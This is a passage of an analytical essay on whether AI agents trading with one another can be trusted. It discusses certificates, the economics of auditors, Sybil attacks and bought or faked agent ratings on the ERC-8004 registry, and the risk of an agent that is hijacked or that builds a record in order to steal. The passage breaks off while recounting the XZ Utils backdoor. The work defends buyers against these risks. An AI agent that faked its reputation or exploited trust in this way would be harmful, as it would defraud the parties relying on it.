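### How much prediction is still needed

Under these arrangements, the buyer still has to predict conduct, but the prediction can be less accurate. With escrow, a rough estimate of the chance of delivery is often good enough. With insurance, the insurer makes the prediction instead. Hua and colleagues consider estimating risk the main obstacle to their scheme, because an insurer that overestimates risk demands needless deposits from good providers, and one that underestimates it goes bankrupt. The buyer also has to choose an escrow agent and an evaluator, presumably by their credentials and reputation.

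Reputation can in turn replace part of a deposit. If getting caught also costs the supplier future business worth *V*, the rule becomes

*D* ≥ (1 − *q*)*G* / *q* − *V*.

The manufacturer that sold one batch a month had future profits worth $19,000. If it would lose all of them when caught, the deposit needed at a 20% chance of detection drops from $24,000 to $5,000. The smaller deposit is enough only if the manufacturer can't return under a new name, and a credential that ties it to a registered company makes that harder.

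*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for trust between agents that ties the level of protection to the value at risk. Under the standard, customer ratings are enough for low-stakes tasks, while high-stakes tasks call for stronger checks, such as a cryptographic proof or having others with money at stake repeat the work. That is sensible for computations, but valves that could stop an assembly line are also high-stakes, and nobody can check them by repeating a calculation. Even with escrow, the company needs a 97.9% chance of delivery, and the better-documented supplier reaches only 94%. Keeping a spare set of valves in stock would probably protect the company better than more evidence about either supplier.

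## Do certified parties behave better than uncertified ones?

A pump company should trust a certified valve supplier more only if good suppliers are more likely than bad ones to hold the certificate. That depends on how much each kind of supplier has to spend to get it. Evidence from website seals and pollution audits suggests that a certificate can be a poor guide to conduct, or even a sign of worse conduct, when its issuer has little reason to be strict.

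### When a certificate is informative

The economist Michael Spence worked out the basic condition in 1973. Let *w* be what a certificate is worth to its holder, for instance in extra orders, and let *c*(good) and *c*(bad) be what good and bad suppliers must spend to get one. The certificate separates them if

*c*(good) < *w* < *c*(bad).

Good suppliers then gain by getting certified, and bad ones would lose money by trying. If *w* is below both costs, nobody applies. If it is above both, everybody applies, and the buyer learns nothing from the certificate.

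Suppose a certificate is worth $5,000 and the auditor charges $1,000 per application. Sound suppliers always pass, so *c*(good) is $1,000. A shoddy supplier that passes one time in ten has to apply ten times on average, so *c*(bad) is $10,000 and it doesn't apply. If the auditor starts passing half the shoddy applicants, *c*(bad) falls to $2,000 and they all apply. To keep them out, the auditor has to catch more than 80% of them. With a $3,000 fee, catching just over 40% would be enough. But no fee works without some inspection, because both kinds of supplier would pay the same.

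Bad suppliers may also value a certificate more than good ones do. In the earlier example, a batch of valves sold for $10,000 earned its maker $1,000 if it was sound and would earn $7,000 if it was shoddy. If a certificate brings in one extra order, and the auditor charges $1,500 and checks nothing, only shoddy suppliers gain by applying, so the certificate is a warning sign. Repeat business can reverse this, since a sound supplier is more likely to keep its customers.

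### Privacy seals on websites

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) looks for this kind of adverse selection among websites. By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a visitor's trust if and only if certified sites are trustworthy more often than uncertified ones. Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites among more than 500,000 of the most visited sites, as ranked by a large US internet provider.

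Edelman measured websites' conduct with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software entered a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware. Edelman then compared the results with the member lists of TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of privacy seals, and its competitor BBBOnline.

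| Group of sites | Untrustworthy | Trustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 50 | 874 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 13,148 | 515,309 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline seal | 3 | 284 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnline seal | 13,196 | 515,898 | 2.5% |

Overall, the odds that a site was untrustworthy were about 1 to 39. TRUSTe had certified 3.8 of every 1,000 untrustworthy sites and 1.7 of every 1,000 trustworthy ones, so the odds for a site with its seal were about 2.2 times as high, or 1 to 17.5 (the 5.4% in the table). Because the certified group included only 50 untrustworthy sites, the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.

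Most sites with the seal were still safe. But an equally poor certificate would matter a great deal in a market with more bad suppliers. If 60% of valve suppliers were reliable, a supplier with such a certificate would have only about a 40% chance of being reliable.

Edelman checked whether something other than the seal explained the gap. Controlling for a site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com or .org weakened the association slightly. Certified sites also tended to be more complex, which gave SiteAdvisor more to flag. Among sites that had forms or downloads, the association was even weaker but still statistically significant, so complexity seems to explain only part of the gap.

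The contrast with BBBOnline is suggestive because the two issuers charged similar fees, up to $7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnline, but vetted applicants differently. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' accounts of their own practices, while BBBOnline evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

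Only three of BBBOnline's 287 sites were bad, compared with about seven expected at the average rate, but that difference could be chance. Edelman writes that the result also held among complex sites, but the coefficient in his table for those sites is negative and not statistically significant. The raw counts are better evidence for preferring BBBOnline's seal to TRUSTe's than for preferring it to no seal. The extra scrutiny was also slow. BBBOnline had a backlog of applications, reported only 631 certificates in all, and later closed the program to new applicants.

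Edelman suggests that sites can keep paying for a worthless seal because some users learn slowly, which lets worse sites that join later benefit from the reputation of the good sites that joined first. By his measure, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 2006 list was longer than the one in the main comparison, so the 3.4% doesn't contradict the 5.4%. However, he applied recent ratings to old member lists, which assumes that the sites' behavior had not changed.

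### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred toward rating sites as untrustworthy. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

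The point about privacy has some force, because TRUSTe promised that a site followed its published privacy policy and gave users notice and choice. One certified site, Maxmoolah, had a policy that allowed it to share email addresses, and an address entered there received 485 messages a week. A site like that could comply with its policy and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The study shows that the seal was a bad guide to things most users care about, but it doesn't establish that certified sites broke their privacy policies more often than others.

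The 12% failure rate is weaker evidence because it doesn't show which applicants failed. Rejecting 12% of applicants at random would leave the proportion of bad ones unchanged.

TRUSTe also responded about four certified sites that Edelman had named. Two had left the program, one was about to undergo new software tests, and TRUSTe said it had listed the other by mistake. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman answered that the two departed sites had held certificates for at least eight and 13 months. He added that six near-identical sites had apparently been listed by mistake too. Even if all seven were among the 50 bad sites in his table, removing them would lower the share of bad sites only to 4.7%, still nearly twice the rate elsewhere. Carolyn Hodge, commenting for TRUSTe, conceded that some companies were no longer in the program because Edelman had pointed them out. This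 suggests that TRUSTe's own monitoring had missed them.

### Licenses for home repairs

A trade license is usually harder to get than a website seal. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) examines licensing on a large US platform where customers request jobs such as plumbing or painting and professionals bid for them. Customers could see each bidder's price, reviews and sometimes a badge confirming a license.

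Professionals who upload a license may differ from those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. The researchers instead used a delay on the platform, which displayed the badge only after verifying the license, typically six days after the upload. The platform's employees said the length of the delay didn't depend on the professional. If customers cared about the badge, the same professional should have won more jobs just after it appeared than just before.

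A typical bid had a 7% chance of success, and that chance did not change detectably, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. A professional's first review raised it by 2.8 points. In a regression covering the same period, even the highest estimate of the badge's effect was equivalent to only cutting a $200 price to about $197. In the version published in 2024, Farronato and colleagues conclude that demand responds more to reviews than to licenses, and report some evidence that customers treat the two as substitutes.

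This evidence concerns what customers pay attention to, not how licensed professionals behave. Customers might ignore the badge because they assume everyone is licensed. In a survey of 5,219 people who had recently hired someone for home improvements, fewer than 1% named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing that person. Although 61% knew the person was licensed, about half of those learned it only when they signed the contract.

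Farronato and colleagues also compared states with stricter and looser rules for the same trade, using an index of fees, exams, training and other requirements. Pest controllers in Oregon, who pay $206 and pass two exams, are close to the average. Plumbers in Rhode Island, who pay $737, pass two exams and need five years' experience, are one standard deviation above it. An increase of one standard deviation went with 2.2% fewer bids and 3.2% higher sale prices. For jobs likely to cost more than $1,000, prices were 21% higher. Customers under stricter rules were no more likely to give five stars or to use the platform again.

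Customer satisfaction is a poor measure of the harms that licensing is supposed to prevent. A customer can tell whether an electrician was punctual but not whether the wiring behind the wall is safe. Suppose bad wiring causes a fire after one job in 10,000, and strict licensing halves that risk. Licensing would then prevent about six fires in the 122,530 completed jobs for which the study measured satisfaction. Even if each of those fires would have changed a customer's five-star rating, the effect would have been far too small for the study to detect. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their study could miss delayed harms and rare, serious mistakes.

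Blair and Fisher (2022), in *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, studied a similar platform, Angi's HomeAdvisor, but measured how licensing affected the availability of providers. They compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border where only one state required a license for a task. Licensing reduced the chance that any provider accepted a customer's request by 13.9 percentage points, or 25%. Customers didn't search more often for licensed services, from which Blair and Fisher infer that licensing brought them no overall benefit. Fisher worked for Angi, which earns money when providers accept requests. The result, again, doesn't show how well the providers worked.

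Spence's condition may help explain why stricter rules raised prices without raising satisfaction. Requirements for fees, minimum ages and years of experience are about as hard for a careful plumber to meet as for a careless one. Raising *c*(good) and *c*(bad) together reduces the number of plumbers without selecting the better ones. An exam does more to select for skill, but a dishonest plumber can also pass it.

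### What an issuer gains by being lenient

Suppose an issuer is deciding whether to pass a doubtful applicant. Let *F* be what it gains by doing so, including future fees, and *L* what it loses if someone exposes the mistake, which happens with probability *q*. Strictness pays only if

*qL* > *F*.

For TRUSTe, *F* was the yearly fee it would lose by refusing a site. Its terms told users not to rely on its certifications, which kept *L* low. Edelman found that TRUSTe's small staff depended mainly on complaints to discover violations. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change its practices or lose its seal. BBBOnline also disclaimed liability, so its better results were probably due more to its initial checks than to liability.

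Repeated checks raise *q* only if the issuer carries them out. In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. It replied that the missed reviews were under 10% of those due and involved clients with multi-year contracts (PNRC, *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe*, 2014). This makes the failure look less widespread, but those clients still displayed a seal that promised a yearly review.

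The best evidence that an issuer's incentives matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with the state regulator and 473 factories. Half the factories kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes together:

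- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool.
- They had an independent agency repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

In terms of the formula, this removed the reward for a favorable report, raised the chance of exposure, and made inaccuracy expensive.

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Some auditors charged less than it would have cost them to take the readings. The new system cut false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The four changes were introduced together, so it isn't clear from the experiment how much each contributed.

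The factories under the new system also polluted less, and the dirtiest improved the most. An accurate audit can therefore change conduct as well as reveal it, if someone acts on the results. Gujarat's regulator, for example, could fine or close a factory.

### Certificates for AI agents

Many of the credentials now proposed for AI agents would be about as easy for dishonest parties to obtain as for honest ones. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, advises organizations to check who operates an agent and what its user has allowed it to do. A fraudulent company can register and authorize an agent as easily as an honest one can. Loosemore also recommends spending caps and renewed confirmation from the user, because a hijacked agent will not stay within its permission. Benchmark credentials like AgentDID's are harder for an incompetent agent to obtain, but no harder for a competent agent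 that is dishonest.

AIUC-1, a certification standard launched in 2025 by the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is meant to assess conduct more directly. It has more than 50 requirements covering risks such as unauthorized actions and leaked data. According to Sensiba, an auditing firm that offers the certification, an auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, and the agent must also be tested with thousands of hostile prompts. These tests should be harder for a badly built agent to pass than for a well-built one.

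AIUC also helps applicants fix weaknesses before it tests them, according to the auditing firm Schellman. The Cloud Security Alliance says the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organizations. If the help removes real faults, it makes bad agents better, which is what a buyer wants, but if it mainly prepares them for the test, it lowers *c*(bad) and makes the certificate less informative.

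Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. A company with ten agents could certify the safest one and let buyers assume the certificate covers them all. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies.

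The insurance could make AIUC stricter, because AIUC loses money when an insured agent causes harm. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the insurance covers both AI vendors and their customers. The effect depends on the coverage limit. Suppose AIUC earns $30,000 by certifying and insuring an agent, and a careless agent is five percentage points more likely than a careful one to cause a $1 million loss. Full coverage would add $50,000 to AIUC's expected costs, so it should refuse the careless agent. With coverage capped at $200,000, the added cost would be only $10,000, and certifying the agent would still be profitable. AIUC could also accept the careless agent at a higher premium, and the premium would then be more informative than the certificate.

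AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. In October 2026, AIUC and the American accountants' association AICPA announced a service that combines AIUC-1 with an established examination of a company's general controls. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the service as a review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

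Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the service but argues that better methods cannot make up for assessors who lack independence. She criticizes a September 2026 White House accord for calling on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators without defining who qualifies or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm, the first that AIUC accredited, would benefit from stricter rules about who may audit, but the Gujarat experiment supports her concern.

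None of these sources compares the later conduct of certified and uncertified agents. That comparison would need a public list of certified agents, a record of incidents that the issuer doesn't control, and many agents, since 287 certified sites were too few to establish that BBBOnline's seal was better than no seal. Until someone does this, the pump company has little basis for treating a certificate as strong evidence that an agent will behave well.

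## Can a track record be faked or abandoned?

The pump company could rely on ratings instead of certificates only if the ratings come from real customers. The rated valve supplier has 48 good ratings out of 50, which puts its estimated chance of delivering at 0.94. Suppose it wrote 38 of the good ones itself. Its real record is then ten good deals and two bad ones, and the estimate falls to 11/14, or 0.79. The $10,000 order needs 0.83, so it is no longer worth placing.

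A track record can be faked or abandoned when identities are easy to create, and a program can create thousands of signing keys with almost no effort. In a *Sybil attack*, one party uses many identities to pose as separate parties, such as 38 satisfied customers. In *whitewashing*, a party drops an identity that has a bad record and starts again under a new one.

### Telling strangers apart

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur argued that a large network cannot prevent one party from posing as many unless some authority certifies that each identity belongs to a different party. Without such an authority, a buyer can test a seller's supposed customers itself or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for others. Neither method works well, even if every message arrives and nobody can break the cryptography.

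To test directly whether two identities belong to different parties, the buyer has to set a task that one party could not do alone. It might send each customer a different puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve, and accept only answers that arrive within that minute. A supplier with 38 such computers could still pass as 38 customers. In general, an attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest honest participant can maintain *ρ* identities, and the buyer can't make the puzzle harder without excluding the weakest participant. The buyer must also test everyone at the same time. If it tests customers as they arrive, one computer can solve the puzzles in turn and pass as 38 customers in 38 minutes.

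Vouching makes it easier to fake customers. If the buyer accepts any customer that three accepted customers vouch for, a supplier that can pass the test three times can vouch for as many fake customers as it likes. Even a supplier with one ordinary computer can create several identities if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 30 such participants, it can present one identity to three of them, another to the next three, and so on, until ten identities each have three honest participants vouching for them.

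Douceur concludes that a network without an authority is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, they all test every identity simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic at large scale. A market where some agents run on laptops and others in data centers fails the first condition.

The argument doesn't show that every attack is profitable, and a buyer might tolerate a few fake customers if each cost enough to create. A system can also rely on an authority implicitly. Some systems identify computers by their internet addresses, so they depend on whoever allocates the addresses, and Douceur warns that a change in allocation could quietly undermine their security. He doesn't explain how an authority should check that nobody registers twice. According to *A Survey of Solutions to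 the Sybil Attack*, in practice this takes a manual or in-person process, which can be expensive and slow.

### The cost of free new names

Whitewashing harms honest newcomers, because others cannot tell them from cheats who have changed names. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much of this harm is unavoidable. In their model, players meet in random pairs. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 2 and its partner loses 1. After every period, a share *α* of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers replaces them. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

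When names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous period and cooperating with everyone else. But if players can change names freely, a player can cheat, take a new name, and receive the cooperation that this rule gives newcomers.

Newcomers therefore have to pay dues. In the arrangement that Friedman and Resnick analyze, veterans cheat newcomers with some probability *q*, and newcomers have to put up with it. A veteran who breaks the rules gains 1 immediately. If it is still in the market next period, which has probability 1 − *α*, it returns as a newcomer. It then risks losing 2 to a veteran, and if it meets another newcomer it misses a chance to gain 1 by collecting dues. Leaving aside accidental mistakes, breaking the rules doesn't pay if

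*q*(1 − *α*)(2 − *α*) ≥ 1.

With *α* = 0.1, veterans must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. An honest newcomer can expect a payoff of −0.05 in its first period instead of 1. The average payoff across the market falls only from 1 to about 0.95, because most meetings are between veterans.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large market where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does appreciably better. If everyone agreed to stop cooperating after any offense, a single mistake would end cooperation across the market. Better record-keeping would not help, because the model already assumes complete and accurate records.

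Their result is also relevant to the pump company's trial orders. A small first order makes the newcomer give up trade, whereas with a discount the buyer gains what the newcomer loses. Friedman and Resnick find that transfers like the discount waste less. But the stakes in their model never vary, so it leaves out the main advantage of a small order, which is that it limits how much the newcomer can steal.

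An entry fee for each new name would make the dues explicit, but a fee large enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor players. Suppose a rich player cares about a dollar only a hundredth as much as a poor one does. With *α* = 0.1, a player stays for ten periods on average, so a poor player gains about 10 from its time in the market. The fee would have to be about 111 to stop a rich player from cheating for a gain of 1, which is far more than the poor player would gain by joining.

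Friedman and Resnick prefer *once-in-a-lifetime identifiers*. An intermediary gives each person a single identifier for a particular market and never issues a replacement. People may still use ordinary names, but other participants will distrust them. With a *blind signature*, the intermediary can do this without learning who holds which identifier. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to an envelope lined with carbon paper:

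1. The applicant writes her new identifier on a letter, seals it in the envelope, and signs the outside with her real name.
2. The intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the outside too. The carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
3. She takes out the letter and shows it to the market. She should wait a while first, or the timing might give her away.

Limiting each person to one identifier still requires someone to check real names, and people could lend theirs to a cheat. An identifier that covers a larger market, such as all online auctions, gives buyers more history to judge, but a seller of sex toys may not want to sell children's toys under the same name. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to principals, since a principal can copy its program at will.

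The model pairs players at random, so a newcomer can't choose who receives its dues. In a market where a newcomer can choose its customers and also invent them, its dues can go to fake customers it controls. Such Sybil attacks therefore reduce what an agent loses by whitewashing, or abandoning a bad record for a new identity.

### An open rating system in use

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for trust between agents, keeps public records, so researchers can see how often track records are faked or abandoned. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a number, which the owner can sell or transfer, and a link to a file describing the agent. Its Reputation Registry stores ratings, which any account can give an agent except the agent's registered owner and operators. A third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet in operation.

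For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to May 13, about 173,000 registrations and 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
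| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a transaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues tested whether an agent's average rating met four conditions for a trustworthy score, and found that it met none.

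Ratings should measure the same thing on the same scale. The registry accepts almost any number with any label, so reviewers have recorded marks out of 5 or 100, yes-or-no answers and dollars of revenue. Even under the label "review", some reviewers on Ethereum seem to have used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one.

A few ratings should not be able to move the score at will. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. Limiting ratings to a maximum *v*ₘₐₓ prevents that trick but leaves a slower one. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of top ratings needed to reach a target *τ* is

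*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (*v*ₘₐₓ − *τ*), rounded up.

An agent with two ratings averaging 80 needs two new ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, since (80 + 80 + 100 + 100)/4 = 90. An agent with 200 ratings and the same average would need 200. Most agents have very few ratings, so the median agent needed only one new rating.

Each rating should reflect a real interaction, but almost none came with a payment record or a reference to a task. Honest customers might not have bothered to attach either, so Xiong and colleagues also looked at the payment histories of reviewers on Base. Only 6.2% had ever sent the kind of transfer used by x402, a payment system for agents. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service.

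Finally, manipulation should cost more than the manipulator can gain from it. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received only $0.70 in total, but that was still 259 times the cost of a rating.

Two further findings suggest that the scores are a poor measure of quality. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the scores on the two chains were practically uncorrelated. On Base, 41% of the rated agents had no link to a registration file, so it is unclear what the reviewers were rating. A separate analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that reputation on Ethereum correlated with activity, but attributed this mostly to busy agents having more chances to receive ratings.

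### How reliable is the detection?

The estimates of coordinated reviewers rely only on where each account's first funds came from. A new blockchain account usually needs currency to pay fees, and the public record shows who first sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer back through these first payments and flagged reviewers with a common source. They ignored smart contracts as sources, since many unrelated people may use the same one.

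This rule can flag innocent reviewers. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange may receive it from the same account, and excluding smart contracts doesn't help if the exchange uses an ordinary account. A company that gives new users a little currency would also make them all look coordinated. Xiong and colleagues report no false-positive rate.

The evidence of coordination is stronger where reviewers share both a funding source and a pattern of behavior. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funding source wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings there. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts were never active again. These reviewers are unlikely to be independent customers. Even if half of all flagged reviewers were innocent,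 between 30% and 45% of reviewers on each chain would still be coordinated.

Coordinated ratings aren't necessarily self-promotion, though. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if sellers were praising themselves. But they had lowered it by about nine points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base. Some of these ratings may come from automated testing services, or from people filling the registry for other reasons. Even so, a buyer should not count ratings from 20 accounts run by one service as 20 separate opinions.

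The method also misses careful attackers who fund each account from a different source. Splitting accounts can distort other statistics too. Ownership of agents appears far more equal on BNB Smart Chain than on Ethereum when measured by the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. But Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* that the Gini coefficient is not Sybil-proof, so the apparent equality could partly reflect owners who use many accounts.

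### The designers' reply

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) has never offered the raw average rating as a trust signal. Its first draft left scoring to outside services and had each agent authorize its clients to rate it. This kept out random spam, but a dishonest agent could authorize its own fake clients. According to a later draft, authorization "only partially mitigates spam, as Sybil attacks are still possible". One participant in the standard's discussion thread wanted to drop the requirement because it discouraged feedback without improving its quality, and the version in use doesn't require authorization.

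The designers see the standard's contribution as making ratings public in a common format. They expected others to build systems that rate the reviewers, so the function that averages an agent's ratings requires the buyer to list which reviewers to include.

This defense of the standard is fair, but it doesn't help a buyer much. A buyer that must list the genuine reviewers has to know which ones are genuine, and Douceur argues that it can't learn this about strangers without an authority. Xiong and colleagues add that the expected systems for rating reviewers don't exist yet. A service called Helixa ignores the raw average and calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but this helps only the buyers who use it.

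### What the repairs would cost

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes, and other developers have proposed extensions to the standard. The proposals differ in what cheating would still be possible and whom buyers would have to trust.

| Repair | What a cheat could still do | Whom buyers must trust | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common scales, medians, limits per account | Open more accounts | Nobody new | Little |
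| Verified proof of payment | Buy from itself | The payment record | Purchases become visible; some real customers can't leave ratings |
| Costs that rise with influence | Pay, if the prize is big enough | A judge, if deposits are at stake | Poorer participants drop out |
| Limits per funding source | Fund each account separately | Whoever traces the money | Unrelated customers of one exchange share one voice |
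| Attested identity | Borrow or set up more identities | An issuer | Everyone who rates must pass a check |

Statistical fixes such as medians and rating limits stop a single absurd rating from ruining a score, but they do little against many plausible ones. Suppose an agent has 50 honest ratings of 70. Lifting its median above 90 would take 51 fake ratings of 100, which would cost about 14 cents on Base. Lifting its average to 90, with ratings limited to 100, would take 100 fake ratings, so the median is easier to manipulate in this case.

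Ratings can come with proof of payment, but at present nobody checks the proofs. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the ratings that had one, the same share as among those without. The registry could check that the payment reached the agent, but a supplier could still fake a sale by sending itself the money from a second account, paying only the transaction fees.

Suppose buyers limit advances to a tenth of a supplier's past deliveries, as described earlier, and count deliveries to anyone. A supplier then needs $100,000 of sales to receive $10,000 in advance. If the payment system charges 2%, faking those sales costs $2,000, and the first theft brings in $10,000. The fee would have to reach 10% to remove the profit, but that would also take the whole $1,000 that an honest manufacturer earns on a $10,000 batch. If buyers instead required $1 million of past sales for the same advance,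 a 1% fee would be enough, but few newcomers could ever build such a record.

Payment proofs also reveal who bought what from whom. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes cryptographic credentials that let reviewers submit ratings without linking the ratings to their accounts. A code called a *nullifier* shows if someone has already used a credential, so they can't use it twice. The scheme protects privacy, but someone has to issue the credentials, and a person who obtains ten can still leave ten ratings.

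Another participant in the standard's forum suggested that agents put up deposits that grow with the value of the tasks they accept, so that ten thousand fake agents would need ten thousand deposits. A reply in the *ERC-8004* thread objected that a single deposit mechanism would not suit AI agents' many uses. To counter whitewashing, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would combine an agent's records from several blockchains and keep penalties in force even after the agent cuts its link to the chain where it incurred them. An agent could still start over with a new identity, so the proposal also discounts short records, which is another form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick described.

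Attested identity is the only one of these repairs that directly addresses Douceur's problem, but it requires the buyer to rely on an issuer again. Ethereum's *ERC-8273* proposes a registry in which attestors vouch for an agent's identity, abilities or reputation. Another Ethereum draft would let named agents endorse one another or refuse to rely on one another. By Douceur's reasoning, such endorsements are useful only if the buyer starts from endorsers it already has grounds to trust.

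Requiring credentials can make a market considerably less open. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, notes that in traditional finance a software agent must pass identity checks, screening for money laundering and a review of who is liable before it can act as a counterparty. On a public blockchain, any program with a wallet can take part. A market could compromise by letting anyone trade but counting ratings only from customers with a credential. The pump company's policy might require proof that each reviewer is a different registered company.

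Requiring each customer to be a certified company would make fake customers much more expensive. Posting 38 ratings on Base costs about ten cents. If setting up and certifying a company costs $200, 38 fake customers cost $7,600. That is still less than the $10,000 the supplier could steal from one buyer, so the credential would reduce the problem without removing it, and it would help less if the issuer were lenient.

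Blind signatures could let these companies prove they are distinct without giving their names, which would protect honest customers' business secrets. But the pump company could not then see whether one person owned the supplier and all 38 of its customers.

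## What happens when an agent changes after it has been trusted?

Even a genuine certificate and honest ratings describe a supplier only as it was when the auditor visited and the customers bought. Suppose a supplier has delivered 50 batches of valves in a row, and its offer for the 51st arrives signed with the usual key. Any of four things may have happened since the last delivery:

- The supplier has replaced its agent's language model, instructions or tools.
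- It has sold its identity, including the record, to someone else.
- An attacker has stolen the key or taken control of the agent.
- The agent is the same as ever, but its principal delivered 50 batches only in order to steal the payment for the 51st.

The signature is valid in every case, so the purchasing agent needs other evidence to notice the difference.

### What a credential and a record would show

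Most credentials remain valid when a supplier changes its agent's software. A credential for authority is still accurate, because the agent is still allowed to sign contracts of up to $20,000 for the same company. A credential for tested ability also remains valid, but it describes software that the supplier no longer uses. The buyer can discover this before ordering only if the credential names the exact software and the buyer can check which software the agent is running. The change doesn't affect the agent's record until the new software has completed some deals, and any early failures are then mixed in with 50 old successes.

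Under Ethereum's ERC-8004 standard, an owner can transfer an agent's identity on a public registry, where a careful customer would see the change at once. But an owner can also sell the secret key privately. A credential that names the old principal becomes false on the day of the sale, though its signature stays valid until the issuer finds out. If someone buys the whole company instead, the credential remains true even though the company has a new owner.

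An agent's record passes unchanged to a new owner, and the highest bidder may be a thief. An honest newcomer that buys a good record can skip its trial orders. If five trial orders would earn it $50 each and five full batches would earn it $1,000 each, the record is worth about 5 × $950 = $4,750 to it. A thief that can use the record to take one $10,000 payment in advance would pay up to $10,000 for it.

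When an agent's key is stolen or the agent is hijacked, its credentials stay valid until the owner notices and tells the issuer, and the issuer withdraws them. A hijacked agent is harder to notice than a stolen key, because it signs with the right key from the right computer and may renew its short-lived credentials on schedule. The agent's record looks good until the victims report their losses, which then count against an owner who may be innocent. Once the owner has regained control, those losses are poor evidence of the owner's honesty but fair evidence of how well it guards its agent.

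A supplier that always planned to steal gives no such signs. Its credentials are still true, and its record looks best just before the theft. The buyer's only warning is the size of the order, since a supplier is tempted to cheat when the immediate gain exceeds the value of its future business.

### Two software packages

In two well-documented cases from software distribution, a publisher gained users' trust with clean releases and then published a harmful one.

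XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began to send him small, useful patches. In 2022, several accounts with almost no other history complained that the project was moving too slowly and urged Collin to appoint another maintainer. By March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases, and one published in February 2024 contained a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many servers.

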